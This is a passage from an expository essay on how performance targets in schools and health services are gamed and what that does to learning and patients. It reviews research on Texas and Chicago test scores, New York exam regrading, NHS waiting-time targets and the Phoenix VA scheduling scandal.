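Klein and colleagues worked at RAND, an American research organization, and published their paper two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was running. Earlier that year, in *Improving Student Achievement*, David Grissmer and other RAND researchers had praised the state's progress, also relying on NAEP.

Grissmer's team compared Texas with other states, using all seven state NAEP tests from 1990 to 1996 and adjusting the results for pupils' backgrounds. Klein's team checked whether the gains on TAAS also appeared on NAEP. It used a different subset of NAEP tests, including the 1998 reading test, and did not adjust for pupils' backgrounds.

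Both teams could therefore be right. Texas may have taught its pupils better than similar states did, while TAAS scores exaggerated how much better. The fourth-grade mathematics results fit this description, since pupils made a real gain on NAEP and a much larger one on TAAS. Education Next, however, concluded that neither study could withstand serious scrutiny.

It also objected to Klein's comparison because Texas wrote TAAS to match its own curriculum, whereas NAEP matches no state's curriculum. Schools that taught the Texas curriculum better would improve more on TAAS, and the extra gain could reflect real knowledge that NAEP didn't test.

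Suppose mathematics consists of ten topics and the state tests five of them. Teachers move time to those five, and pupils' scores rise by 6 points on the tested topics and fall by 2 on the rest. A test of all ten topics would show a gain of only 2 points. Nobody has cheated, and pupils know more about the tested topics. The 6-point gain is misleading only if people read it as a gain in mathematics as a whole, which the public usually does.

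Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, examined this explanation using results for individual questions on TAAS and NAEP. Several obvious differences between the exams, including NAEP's open-ended questions and its use of calculators and rulers, did not explain the gap. Differences in skills and format did explain the extra improvement on TAAS among fourth-graders, so the objection about content holds for them. These differences did not explain the extra improvement among eighth-graders, which must have had another cause.

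Jacob also found considerable score inflation in several other states, some with quite different testing systems. According to the federal grant notice for his project, IES's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2003), researchers had already documented a gap between NAEP and local test results in Kentucky and Texas. Klein and colleagues cite an earlier RAND study of high-stakes testing, by Koretz and Barron (1998), among the evidence that scores had become inflated outside Texas.

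### Are the stakes to blame, or the security?

*The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) argues that poor test security caused the inflated scores that researchers have blamed on high stakes. Its main evidence comes from John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia physician who reported in 1987 that elementary pupils in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial achievement tests. School districts bought these tests and gave them without outside supervision. Staff could read the questions beforehand, allow extra time, reuse the same version each year and mark the answers themselves.

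According to Phelps, however, only one of the tests Cannell examined had serious consequences set by a state. Phelps also finds that scores were more inflated in states with low achievement, whether or not those states also had a high-stakes test. He concludes that lax test security causes inflation regardless of the stakes.

Phelps makes a good case that score inflation does not require formal penalties. But he counts only consequences defined in law or regulations as stakes, and he describes administrators who advertised artificial gains as proof of their own performance. Those administrators had a reason to want high scores even without formal stakes. Lax security gives people an opportunity to cheat, but they still need a motive. Lax security also doesn't explain coaching, which requires no security breach when a state publishes its old questions.

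Stakes and security usually vary together, so their effects are hard to separate. Two later studies help separate them, because Chicago raised the stakes of an existing test in 1996, and New York changed who marked its exams while the pass marks still applied.

### How answer sheets exposed cheating in Chicago

*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) examined every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, from 1993 to 2000. It looked for classes in which a teacher or administrator had probably altered answer sheets or given pupils the answers.

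They began with scores. If a teacher cheats, the class's scores should jump in one year and then rise very little or fall in the next, because the pupils haven't learned what their scores imply. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class from 0 to 1 by its average gain, ranked the same pupils again by their gain the following year, and calculated

(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)².

A class ranked 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next gets 1.81, close to the maximum of 2. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.50, because its pupils keep most of what they learned, and it would get 1.15.

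They then examined the answers themselves for four suspicious patterns:

- **An improbable block.** Many pupils give identical answers to a run of consecutive questions. Fifteen weak pupils who all get the last five questions right are suspicious, because the last questions are usually the hardest.
- **General similarity.** Pupils' answers across the whole test resemble each other more than their past scores, later scores and backgrounds would predict.
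- **Uneven similarity.** Answers match closely on some questions but not on others, as they would if someone had changed only certain answers.
- **Hard questions right and easy ones wrong.** Pupils' correct answers fall on different questions from those of other pupils with the same total score.

An honest class can have large score swings or suspicious answers by chance. The two signs were only weakly related across most classes, but large score swings were far more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt assumed the weak relationship would also hold in this group if nobody had cheated. They used it to estimate how many classes would show both signs by chance, and attributed the excess to cheating.

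By this method, an estimated 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classes a year had cheating on at least one of four tests, depending on how extreme a class had to be to count. Jacob and Levitt summarize this as at least 4 to 5 per cent. They assumed, but could not observe directly, that the weak relationship would also have held among the most suspicious classes.

In their simulations, the method missed a good deal of cheating but rarely flagged an honest teacher. It found no cheating when they assigned pupils to imaginary classes at random. When they changed six answers to correct ones for half of a real class, it detected the changes less than 60 per cent of the time, and when they changed three answers for a quarter of the class, only 4 per cent of the time. It flagged a simulated good teacher, who raised scores as much as the six-answer changes did, in only 2 per cent of cases.

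The best check came in spring 2002, when the Chicago schools retested 117 classes under close supervision a few weeks after the regular exam. Jacob and Levitt had chosen most of the classes based on their scores and answers, and the rest at random. The table gives average gains since spring 2001 on the test's standard scale.

| Type of class | Reading, regular exam | Reading, retest | Mathematics, regular exam | Mathematics, retest |
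|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | – | 16.9 | – |

In the classes with the strongest signs of cheating, more than half of the reading gain disappeared. Classes with large gains and normal answers kept nearly all of their gains, so the method could distinguish good teaching from fraud. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003) reports that the school system later investigated 29 cases.

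The retest also suggests that pupils in the classes with large, suspicious gains had learned about as much in a year as Chicago pupils generally. Their scores were badly inflated, but there is no sign that they had fallen behind. Pupils in the classes with suspicious answers but ordinary gains had learned only about half the usual amount. Jacob and Levitt had picked these classes as probable cases of weak teachers hiding poor results. The cheating may not have caused the poor teaching, but it made pupils who needed help look as if they were doing fine.

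Cheating increased when the stakes rose. From 1996 Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and a school that failed to improve could lose its whole staff. The city also began to hold back pupils in certain grades if they scored too low. The general rate of cheating on a given test was 1.1 per cent, and each policy raised the rate by roughly half a percentage point in classes one standard deviation below average. High-achieving classes, which were unlikely to be affected by either policy, showed no significant change.

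This is evidence against Phelps's claim that stakes don't matter, but the same study supports his concern about test security. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' exam were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat. Cheating was much rarer in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to falsify two different tests.

Cheating also clustered within schools, which may mean that principals or test coordinators sometimes organized it. After the retests, the Chicago authorities began disciplinary action against principals as well as teachers. In Atlanta, state investigators reported in 2011 that the superintendent's office had pressed principals to meet score targets, and that principals had in turn pressed their teachers. Prosecutors later charged the former superintendent. A district that rewards principals for scores and also has them supervise the tests relies on people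 with a strong interest in the result to report it honestly.

### Pass marks in New York

New York's high school pupils take the Regents Examinations, which are scored from 0 to 100. During the 2000s a pupil needed 65 in each of five core subjects for a standard Regents diploma, while 55 was enough for a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, and they had to re-mark mathematics and science papers that first scored between 60 and 64.

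Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied 1.6 million of these exams in New York City from 2004 to 2010. In a large population, the number of pupils at each score should change smoothly from one score to the next, but they found too few scores just below 55 and 65 and too many at or just above them, a pattern called bunching.

To measure the inflation, Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the distribution, leaving out the scores near each pass mark, and used the curve to estimate how many pupils would have received those scores under honest marking. They averaged the number missing below the pass mark and the excess at or above it. By this estimate, teachers had inflated the scores on about 6 per cent of all exams, and on 44 per cent of those near enough to a pass mark for a small change to matter.

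If teachers were correcting honest mistakes when they marked borderline papers again, they corrected only mistakes that had cost pupils marks, and they stopped once the pupil passed. The city's tests for younger pupils also had important pass marks, but the state marked them centrally, and their scores showed no bunching.

Newspapers exposed the practice in February 2011, and in May the state ordered schools to stop re-marking borderline papers. Teachers had inflated between 62 and 73 per cent of borderline scores at the 65 mark in June 2010, but only between 13 and 17 per cent a year later. In 2012 some schools sent their papers to central locations to be marked by teachers from other schools. Inflation fell to almost nothing for those schools and stayed at about 12 per cent for the rest. By June 2013 all the city's high schools had central marking and the bunching had disappeared.

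This evidence strongly supports Phelps, because the inflation stopped once pupils' own teachers no longer marked the papers, even though pupils still needed 65 to graduate. Pressure on schools does not explain the inflation either. Teachers inflated 60 per cent of borderline scores before the federal and city accountability systems existed, and 42 per cent after both were in place. Schools with poor city grades inflated about as many scores as those with good grades, and offering teachers bonuses in a randomized trial did not increase inflation.

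Dee and colleagues think teachers most likely wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. The pass mark was still a target, because a diploma depended on it, but teachers seem to have acted for their pupils' benefit rather than their own. Campbell's law fits this case in that a decision rested on the scores and people corrupted them. The case does not fit the broader claim that more pressure on an institution always brings more corruption.

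Dee and colleagues also used the end of the practice to estimate its effects on pupils, comparing borderline pupils before and after the reforms with pupils who had passed more comfortably. An inflated score raised a borderline pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. It reduced the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, though that estimate is imprecise (standard error 5.1).

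These averages combine very different results. Dee and colleagues estimate that of every 100 pupils whose scores teachers would have inflated under the old rules but who failed under the new ones, about 50 retook the exam, passed and graduated with a normal diploma. About 23 never passed but would not have graduated anyway, and about 17 lost a diploma that an inflated score would have given them. The remaining 10 studied further, passed, and took advanced courses that they would otherwise have skipped.

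The old practice had probably reduced what those 10 pupils learned, because an undeserved pass removed their reason to study the material. Inflation also reduced a pupil's chance of scoring 75 or more within two years by 14.4 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of lost knowledge, because pupils who have passed usually don't retake the exam and so can't record a higher score. The result for advanced courses does not have this problem. But the practice benefited the 17 pupils for whom the diploma may have mattered more than another attempt at algebra.

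### Whether pupils learned less

The New York results concern pupils whose marks teachers falsified, so they don't settle whether pupils in Texas or Chicago would have known more if nobody had rewarded test scores.

The NAEP results from Texas suggest that any damage to reading and mathematics was modest, since pupils improved in both at roughly the national rate. However, comparing two tests of the same pupils cannot show whether Texas would have done better or worse without TAAS. It also cannot detect losses in subjects that neither test covers. The school day has a fixed length, so time spent on test practice must come from something else, perhaps history or music.

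National evidence from NAEP, the unrewarded test, is mixed. A later article in Education Next reports that Carnoy and Loeb found larger gains in NAEP mathematics scores between 1996 and 2000 in states with stronger accountability systems. If they are right, pressure on schools can improve learning even though it also inflates the state's own scores. The same article reports that Fuller and colleagues found a widening gap between state test results and NAEP results after No Child Left Behind, the 2001 federal law that required every state to test pupils and rate its schools. They also concluded that fourth-graders' progress had slowed. Neither finding isolates the effect of making test scores a target, because states differ in more than their testing policies and much else changed after 2001.

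Outright cheating may do lasting harm in some places. Dee and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Apperson, Bueno and Sass, which found that pupils from middle schools where cheating had occurred were more likely to drop out of high school. They also cite a study of Romania, where fraud fell after the authorities installed cameras in exam rooms, but so did poor students' access to college. Cheating can hide a pupil's need for help, but it can also help a pupil pass a test that would otherwise have held them back without benefiting them.

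Researchers can measure a target's effect on learning by comparing pupils whose schools faced the target with similar pupils whose schools did not. They can compare the pupils' results on tests of knowledge and their later outcomes that teachers do not mark, such as adult earnings.

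## Clinical targets checked against surveys, time records and inquiries

Someone has to decide when to start and stop the clock on a waiting time, and that person often works for the hospital or ambulance service whose reputation depends on the result. Waiting times can therefore be manipulated, even though they look harder to distort than test scores because a clock measures them.

### England's star ratings

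From 2001 to 2005, every trust in England's National Health Service (NHS) received a published annual rating of zero to three stars. A trust is an organization that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services. Each rating summarized performance on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which were key targets, and managers whose trusts did badly were at greater risk of losing their jobs. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the ratings as a process of naming and shaming. A longer study by Bevan and Hood, *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet planning.

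The reported gains were large. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients in accident and emergency (A&E) departments spent more than four hours there. By the spring of 2004 the figure was 5.3 per cent, even though more people were using the departments. Since 1996, ambulance trusts had been expected to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. The eight-minute standard became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent. The slower trusts seem to have changed what they did only once their ratings depended on meeting the standard.

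Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they can be compared with England. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had officially waited more than 12 months for a first planned admission to hospital. The figures were 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Extra money probably doesn't explain the difference, because all four countries raised health spending substantially. According to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, an account of Bevan's research by his own university, Scotland later matched England's performance after it strengthened accountability for meeting targets.

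This is good evidence that the ratings lowered reported waits, but weaker evidence about actual waits, because English managers also had more reason than Welsh ones to misreport them. Bevan had led work on the ratings at the Commission for Health Improvement, which regulated NHS quality. He later argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that the improvements were real and that the previous system had rewarded failure, but in 2006 he and Hood had written that nobody knew how far the gains were genuine.

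### What emergency patients remembered

In 2004/05, officials reported that 96 per cent of A&E patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they had.

Hospitals did not necessarily falsify a fifth of their records, because patients may misremember how long they waited. Government auditors also found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded the time, and most of the computer systems were older than the targets. A hospital's figure could also be accurate but unrepresentative. The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, reported that many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when officials measured their performance. Patients who came in other weeks could have waited much longer.

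Part of the gap between the official and survey figures may be older than the target, so the change over time is more informative. In the 2002/03 survey, 69 per cent of patients reported spending less than four hours in the emergency department, and that share rose by 8 points in two years. Whether the official figure improved faster depends on the starting point. The auditors' figure for 2002 implies that 77 per cent of patients left within four hours, which would make the official gain 19 points, more than half of it inflation. But for 2002/03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially reached 90 per cent. Measured from 90 per cent, the official gain is about 6 points, no larger than the one patients reported. Either way, emergency patients seem to have got through faster, though whether fewer of them died as a result is a separate question.

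### A spike at eight minutes

Ambulance records themselves contain evidence of tampering. In some trusts the number of responses spiked at eight minutes, much as scores bunched at the pass marks in New York's school exams. The spike strongly implies that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes. The Commission for Health Improvement found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times in this way.

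These corrections probably cannot account for the whole improvement. The worst performance rose from about 40 per cent to nearly 70. Corrections alone could have produced that rise only if a trust had responded to roughly three in ten of its emergency calls between eight and nine minutes after the clock started. But trusts could also influence the figure in other ways. The rules did not make clear when the clock started, and the share of calls that trusts classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. A trust could in principle improve its percentage by giving a lower category to calls it expected to reach late.

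A&E waiting times also had a peak at four hours, though a much less pronounced one. It is harder to interpret, because a peak just inside the limit could come from nurses hurrying to find beds for patients who had waited three hours and fifty minutes, or from false entries.

### Which practices hurt patients

Bevan and Hood collected examples from inspections, audits, surveys and a parliamentary inquiry. Some practices only improved the figures, while others left patients worse off.

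| What staff or managers did | Measure inflation | Harm to the good |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded ambulance responses of eight to nine minutes as under eight | Yes | None shown |
| Kept patients in ambulances outside A&E until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours | Yes, because the wait outside did not count | Probably, because the ambulances could not answer other calls |
| Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, to meet a 12-hour limit on admitting emergency patients to a bed | Yes | None shown, but patients did not get a proper bed |
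| Cancelled operations while officials were measuring A&E waits | Yes, if people read the result as typical of the year | Yes, for patients whose operations were delayed |
| Moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns (alleged) | No, the faster responses were real | Yes, for people in rural areas |
| Cancelled or delayed follow-up eye appointments to see new patients sooner | No, new patients did wait less | Yes, some existing patients lost sight |

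The clearest case of harm is at Bristol Eye Hospital, which had a target for how long new outpatients waited but none for follow-up appointments, though many eye diseases need regular monitoring. Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled this problem, in which rewarding one task draws effort away from others. In clinical incident reports, staff attributed 25 patients' loss of sight over two years to cancelled and delayed follow-ups. Bevan and Hood think this is probably an undercount.

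Accounts of the finding became less accurate as it spread. It appeared in *On target?* (2003), a report by MPs on the Public Administration Select Committee. Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003) said that 25 people "went blind or lost some of their sight", which covers a wide range of injuries. The committee's chairman later complained in Parliament that the press had inflated the number of patients from tens to hundreds and then thousands (Hansard, 2004). He apologized to the hospital's medical director, whom reporters had asked how many people he had blinded that week.

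The 25 cases in the original count establish that the target hurt particular people. But some new patients presumably kept their sight because a doctor saw them sooner, and nobody counted them, so the target's overall effect on the hospital's patients is unknown.

### Altered waiting lists

The National Audit Office's *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* (2001) examined nine trusts that had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Accountancy Age's *NHS waiting lists 'manipulated'* (2001) quotes the auditors calling the adjustments "a major breach of public trust". Some junior staff had followed an established but incorrect procedure, while other changes looked like deliberate manipulation. In five of the nine trusts, the adjustments came to light only under pressure from outsiders.

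Bevan and Hood include these cases in their evidence on the star-rating years, but trusts made most of the adjustments before the ratings began. The dates a health minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 2002) start in 1996 for one London trust and generally end in 2000 or 2001. The cases are evidence that trusts manipulated waiting lists under the earlier, milder waiting-time targets, but not that star ratings made the practice more common.

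The Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending in England, spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002, when the star ratings were in force. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 trusts and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three, although careful manipulation would have left no evidence. After the star ratings ended, the National Audit Office's *NHS waiting times elective care England* found mistakes and inconsistent methods in how trusts recorded waits under an 18-week standard introduced in 2008.

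### Four states behind one good result

When a trust reports that it has met a target, Bevan and Hood distinguish four possible states of affairs:

1. All is well, including in the parts of the service that nobody measures.
2. The measured service is as good as it looks, but at the cost of unacceptably poor performance elsewhere, as at the eye hospital.
3. The figures look fine, but staff have acted against the purpose of the target, as when they kept patients waiting in ambulances.
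4. The trust missed the target and hid the failure by manipulating the data, as with the corrected response times.

A large hospital could be in several of these states at once. Officials who see only the reported figure cannot tell which states it is in unless they know how honest the people reporting it are. Bevan and Hood describe staff who range from "saints", who volunteer their own failings, to "rational maniacs", who manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Honesty may also decline under a target, because managers who report truthfully see others gain by gaming.

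A systematic audit could have separated at least the fourth state from the others, but the government had none, and much of the data came from the trusts being rated. Bevan and Hood call this an "audit hole" and raise the suspicion that ministers who had promised shorter waits preferred not to check. Goodhart had a similar suspicion about central banks.

An audit of the data would still not have detected poor care that no target covered. Bevan and Hood cite a study by Rowan and colleagues that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult intensive care. A clinical service could be dreadful in a three-star trust or excellent in one with no stars.

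### Mid Staffordshire

Mid Staffordshire, an NHS trust in the English Midlands, gave many of its patients appalling care between 2005 and 2009. The Health Foundation's *'The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry' final report* describes two inquiries, both led by the barrister Robert Francis. The first, in 2010, exposed the failures of care. The second, which reported in 2013, examined why the many organizations responsible for overseeing the trust had not stopped them.

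In 2005 the trust's board decided to seek foundation status. To qualify, a trust had to show sound finances and meet performance targets, including ones for waiting times (Bidgood 2013, *NHS standards*). Francis blamed the suffering mainly on the board, which had not listened to patients, had not corrected known deficiencies and had tolerated poor standards. In his covering letter, quoted in HFMA's *The Francis report*, he wrote that this failure was "in part the consequence" of a focus on national access targets and on the trust's finances.

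The words "in part" are important because the trust was also cutting staff, and an inquiry into one trust cannot separate the effect of the waiting-time targets from the effect of having fewer nurses. The access targets were also national, so they cannot by themselves explain why this trust did so much worse than others. The inquiry has very strong evidence that patients came to harm, but its evidence about the targets supports the narrower claim that they gave a bad board something other than its patients to focus on.

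Newspapers and commentators often attached a number of deaths to the scandal. Even the fact-checking organization Full Fact wrote in *First, do no harm* (2013), on the day the second report came out, that the failings had "resulted in up to 1200 deaths". The second inquiry's task was to examine oversight, not to count deaths. A high death rate is a reason to investigate a hospital, but calculating how many people poor care killed requires an estimate of how many would have died under good care. The trust's death rate helped expose the failings, but according to Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013), the truth came out mainly because a determined group of patients and relatives kept complaining. Regional and national officials had scrutinized the trust for its foundation application and missed the failings.

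### Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) examined allegations that staff in Phoenix, Arizona, had hidden long waits and that veterans had died as a result.

VA wrote its goal of giving patients appointments within 14 days into employees' performance contracts. The Phoenix director also set a "Wildly Important Goal" for access to primary care, and the hospital displayed each clinic's progress on posters. Doctors' performance pay depended partly on how soon they had a free appointment. The director received a pay rise and an award of $8,495 after claiming dramatic improvements, but VA later took both back.

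Staff had two main ways of shortening the recorded waits. One applied to existing patients, whose wait ran from the date they wanted to the date of the appointment. Many schedulers first found an open slot and asked whether the patient could accept it, then left the program, started again, and entered the slot's date as the date the patient had wanted. This made the recorded wait zero. Of the 40 schedulers and supervisors the inspectors asked, 30 based the desired date on what was available, and 10 of those said they had been taught to do so.

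For new patients, the recorded wait began only when a scheduler created an appointment or put the patient on the official electronic list. If a veteran telephoned on 1 March, and a clerk printed the request, kept it in a drawer until 1 June and then booked an appointment for 10 June, the system would show a wait of nine days instead of 101. Twenty-eight of 55 staff said they had made or received such printouts. The inspectors found about 1,400 veterans on the official list and more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it.

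A sample of 226 new patients at the Phoenix VA had waited 115 days on average, whereas the official figure was 24 days. The Associated Press' *Highlights of the VA investigators' interim report* (2014) said somebody had "falsified" the records to produce the lower figure. The inspectors themselves, quoted in Phoenix New Times' *Phoenix VA Investigation*, attributed most of the discrepancy to delays before anyone created an appointment. They also noted that at least a quarter of these veterans had received some care in the meantime, for example in an emergency room.

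A delay of that kind may be a trick or a backlog, and the hospital's emails are consistent with either. In February 2014 Dr Burke, who worked there, noticed that the clinic was seeing half of its new patients within 14 days, although it had more than 1,000 people on a list meant for those who could not be seen within 90. He asked whether clerks had orders not to book later appointments, and was told they did not. He guessed that the clerks were so far behind that they filled only the next few weeks' slots. When they became more efficient, the proportion seen within 14 days fell from 50 to 35 per cent. A month later a doctor at another VA hospital asked how Phoenix had cut its waits so sharply, and Burke asked a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?" Whether or not anyone intended it, the hospital scored better on the measure when it neglected its list.

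Some suspicious records had innocent explanations. Because of a data-entry fault, national data showed fewer than 300 people on the Phoenix list. Some staff suspected their colleagues when dead veterans reappeared on the list. In the seven cases the inspectors could trace, an automatic routine had restored the names because nobody had entered a date of death.

The claim that 40 veterans had died while waiting drew the most attention. *Statement of Richard J. Griffin* (Griffin, 2014), the acting inspector general's testimony to the Senate, explains that the claim came from a retired Phoenix doctor who could not supply 40 names. The inspectors found 40 people who had died while on the electronic list, but the wait had not necessarily caused their deaths. One patient was already seeing a VA heart specialist and was waiting for a general doctor.

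Clinicians reviewed the records of 3,409 patients, including 293 who had died. They found 28 patients with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. They could not "conclusively assert" that a lack of timely care had caused the deaths, but they did not rule it out.

Reported performance at Phoenix was certainly inflated. It is less clear how much harm the target did, because the hospital had too few doctors and would have had long waits anyway. The false figures made the waits worse by hiding the shortage from officials who could have sent help, and requests kept in a drawer were easily forgotten. One scheduler also said that nurses and doctors had ordered staff to cancel appointments, depriving those patients of care, so that the next free slot would fall within the target.

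### Motive, method and prevalence

Inquiries are good at establishing how and why people gamed a target. The Phoenix inspectors interviewed 79 staff involved in scheduling and went through more than a million emails. They could ask a clerk what she had done and who had told her to, which researchers can't learn by comparing test scores or waiting times.

Inquiries start where somebody has complained, so the places they examine are unlikely to be typical. After Phoenix became national news, the inspector general received about 445 allegations about other VA facilities and opened investigations at 93 sites. The investigators confirmed that manipulation was widespread, but the number of sites investigated depended partly on publicity and the willingness of staff to speak up. Inquiries also usually leave out hospitals that faced the same target and treated their patients well, so their findings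 cannot show how often such a target leads to disaster.

Bevan and Hood put the share of English organizations caught gaming at between 7 and 33 per cent. The lower figure comes from the Audit Commission, which caught three of 41 trusts, and the higher one comes from ambulance services. The two figures cover different services and different kinds of gaming, so the range is not an estimate for the NHS as a whole. It also excludes organizations that gamed a target undetected.

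To estimate a rate, auditors would have to check records in the same way at randomly chosen hospitals. Bevan and Hood recommended random visits for another reason, as a deterrent, like speed cameras that may or may not be switched on. Visits also let worried employees report their concerns. Inspectors of American and Australian nursing homes rarely leave without a useful tip from staff. When Bevan and Hood were writing, however, English regulators were moving towards self-assessment and data collected without visits.

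## Natural experiments on whether targets improved health and schooling

Researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment to estimate how many emergency patients would have died if England had never set a waiting-time target. In a natural experiment, a law or administrative rule changes incentives for some people but not for similar people. Hospital records alone can't provide this number, even if they are flawless.

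One kind of natural experiment compares outcomes before and after a policy starts, in places with and without it. Suppose the death rate among heart patients falls from 10 to 8 per cent in a state that adopts a target, and from 10 to 9 per cent in states that do not. If all the states would otherwise have followed the same trend, the target saved one patient in a hundred. Researchers cannot observe whether they would have, so they usually check whether the trends matched in earlier years.

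Another kind of natural experiment relies on a cutoff. A school where 49 per cent of pupils pass may get a worse rating than one where 51 per cent do, although the two schools are otherwise much alike. If their pupils later fare differently, the rating is a likely cause. This comparison fails if schools can move themselves above the cutoff, as teachers in New York moved pupils above the pass mark, but an unusual number of schools just above the cutoff is useful evidence that they did so.

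Both designs work best when the people under pressure do not record the outcome themselves. A hospital may misreport when a patient left, but it has much less control over the national register of deaths.

### England's four-hour target

From December 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of A&E patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the requirement to 95 per cent in November 2010. By 2011/12, a hospital that missed the standard in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who exceeded the limit, more than twice what it earned from an average patient. Some hospitals gamed the target, but that doesn't show whether the target made patients better or worse off.

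Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied the four-hour waiting target in English emergency departments, using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no English hospitals without the target for comparison and no systematic data on waits from before it, so they relied on a large spike in departures just before four hours. More than 10 per cent of patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit, according to *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), a summary by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the three researchers worked.

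Gruber and colleagues estimated when patients would have left without the incentive by fitting a smooth curve to the number of departures in each ten-minute interval, much as Dee and colleagues did with New York's exam scores. They excluded departures between 180 and 400 minutes from the fit, choosing 400 because with that cutoff the surplus of patients before the limit equalled the shortage after it.

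Comparing the curve with the actual counts, they estimated that the target cut the average stay by 7 minutes across all patients and by 21 minutes, or 8 per cent, among those in the affected range. In a 2018 version of the paper, Gruber and colleagues had estimated 19 minutes for the affected range. Patients who would have stayed past the limit without the target, but left before it, had their stays shortened by 59 minutes on average.

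The effect on deaths is harder to estimate because, under the target, the group leaving between three and four hours included patients who would otherwise have left later, and those patients tend to be sicker. Gruber and colleagues therefore worked out what the group's death rate would have been if the target had changed only who was in it, and compared this with the actual rate.

For example, suppose that 70 per cent of the group would have left in that hour anyway and have a 2.6 per cent risk of dying within 30 days. The other 30 per cent would have left later and have a 3.4 per cent risk. The expected death rate is 0.7 × 2.6 + 0.3 × 3.4 = 2.84 per cent. If only 2.44 per cent die, the target appears to have reduced deaths by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent. These inputs are invented, but the result matches the fall in 30-day deaths that Gruber and colleagues found among affected patients.

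The same method showed that the target changed medical decisions:

| Outcome for affected patients | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Tests in the emergency department | 0.1 more per patient (4.6 per cent) |
| Treatments in the emergency department | No detectable change |
| Admissions to a ward | 4.6 percentage points more (12 per cent) |
| Procedures and length of stay on the ward | No detectable change |
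| Cost over 30 days | About 5 per cent more |
| Deaths within 30 days | 0.4 percentage points fewer (14 per cent) |
| Deaths within a year | About 0.3 percentage points fewer (3 per cent) |

Doctors seem to have ordered an extra test where they might otherwise have watched the patient for longer. Gruber and colleagues call the extra admissions placeholders, because they ended the patient's measured wait but involved very little treatment. About three-quarters of these patients would otherwise have gone home. Critics of the target had said for years, correctly, that this kind of distortion was happening.

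The benefit shrank over time. On the rounded figures, roughly a quarter of the patients whom the target saved in the first month had died within a year, which is unsurprising because they were very ill. Even assuming that the benefit lasted only one year, Gruber and colleagues estimated the cost at $43,000 per year of life saved, close to the most the NHS was usually willing to pay. They estimated that the target kept 17,800 people alive for at least 30 days in 2012/13. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates about 15,000 fewer deaths for the same year, counting deaths within a year of the visit.

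### Why they credit shorter waits

The target shortened waits and increased admissions, and either change could have saved lives. To separate their effects, Gruber and colleagues looked for groups of patients for whom the target had changed one much more than the other.

They first compared 36 kinds of diagnosis. The target shortened waits most for the most dangerous conditions but raised admissions about equally for all 36. Deaths fell most for the conditions with the largest cuts in waits. They then compared crowded days, when the wards were full, with other days. On crowded days the target cut waits by about as much but produced fewer extra admissions. If the extra admissions had been saving lives, the target should have prevented fewer deaths on those days, but it prevented about as many.

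The causes of death also fit this explanation. The target had its largest effects on patients with sepsis, strokes and other vascular emergencies, who are known to benefit from prompt treatment, and it had no significant effect on deaths from cancer. Nearly half of the time saved came from seeing a doctor sooner, and most of the rest from spending less time in the emergency department before specialist care began.

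This is good evidence against the admissions explanation, though Gruber and colleagues call it "highly suggestive" rather than proof. But anything that cut every patient's risk by the same proportion would save the most lives among those with the most dangerous conditions, whether or not it worked through speed. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of shorter waits from that of the extra tests, which may have caught some strokes that a doctor would have missed.

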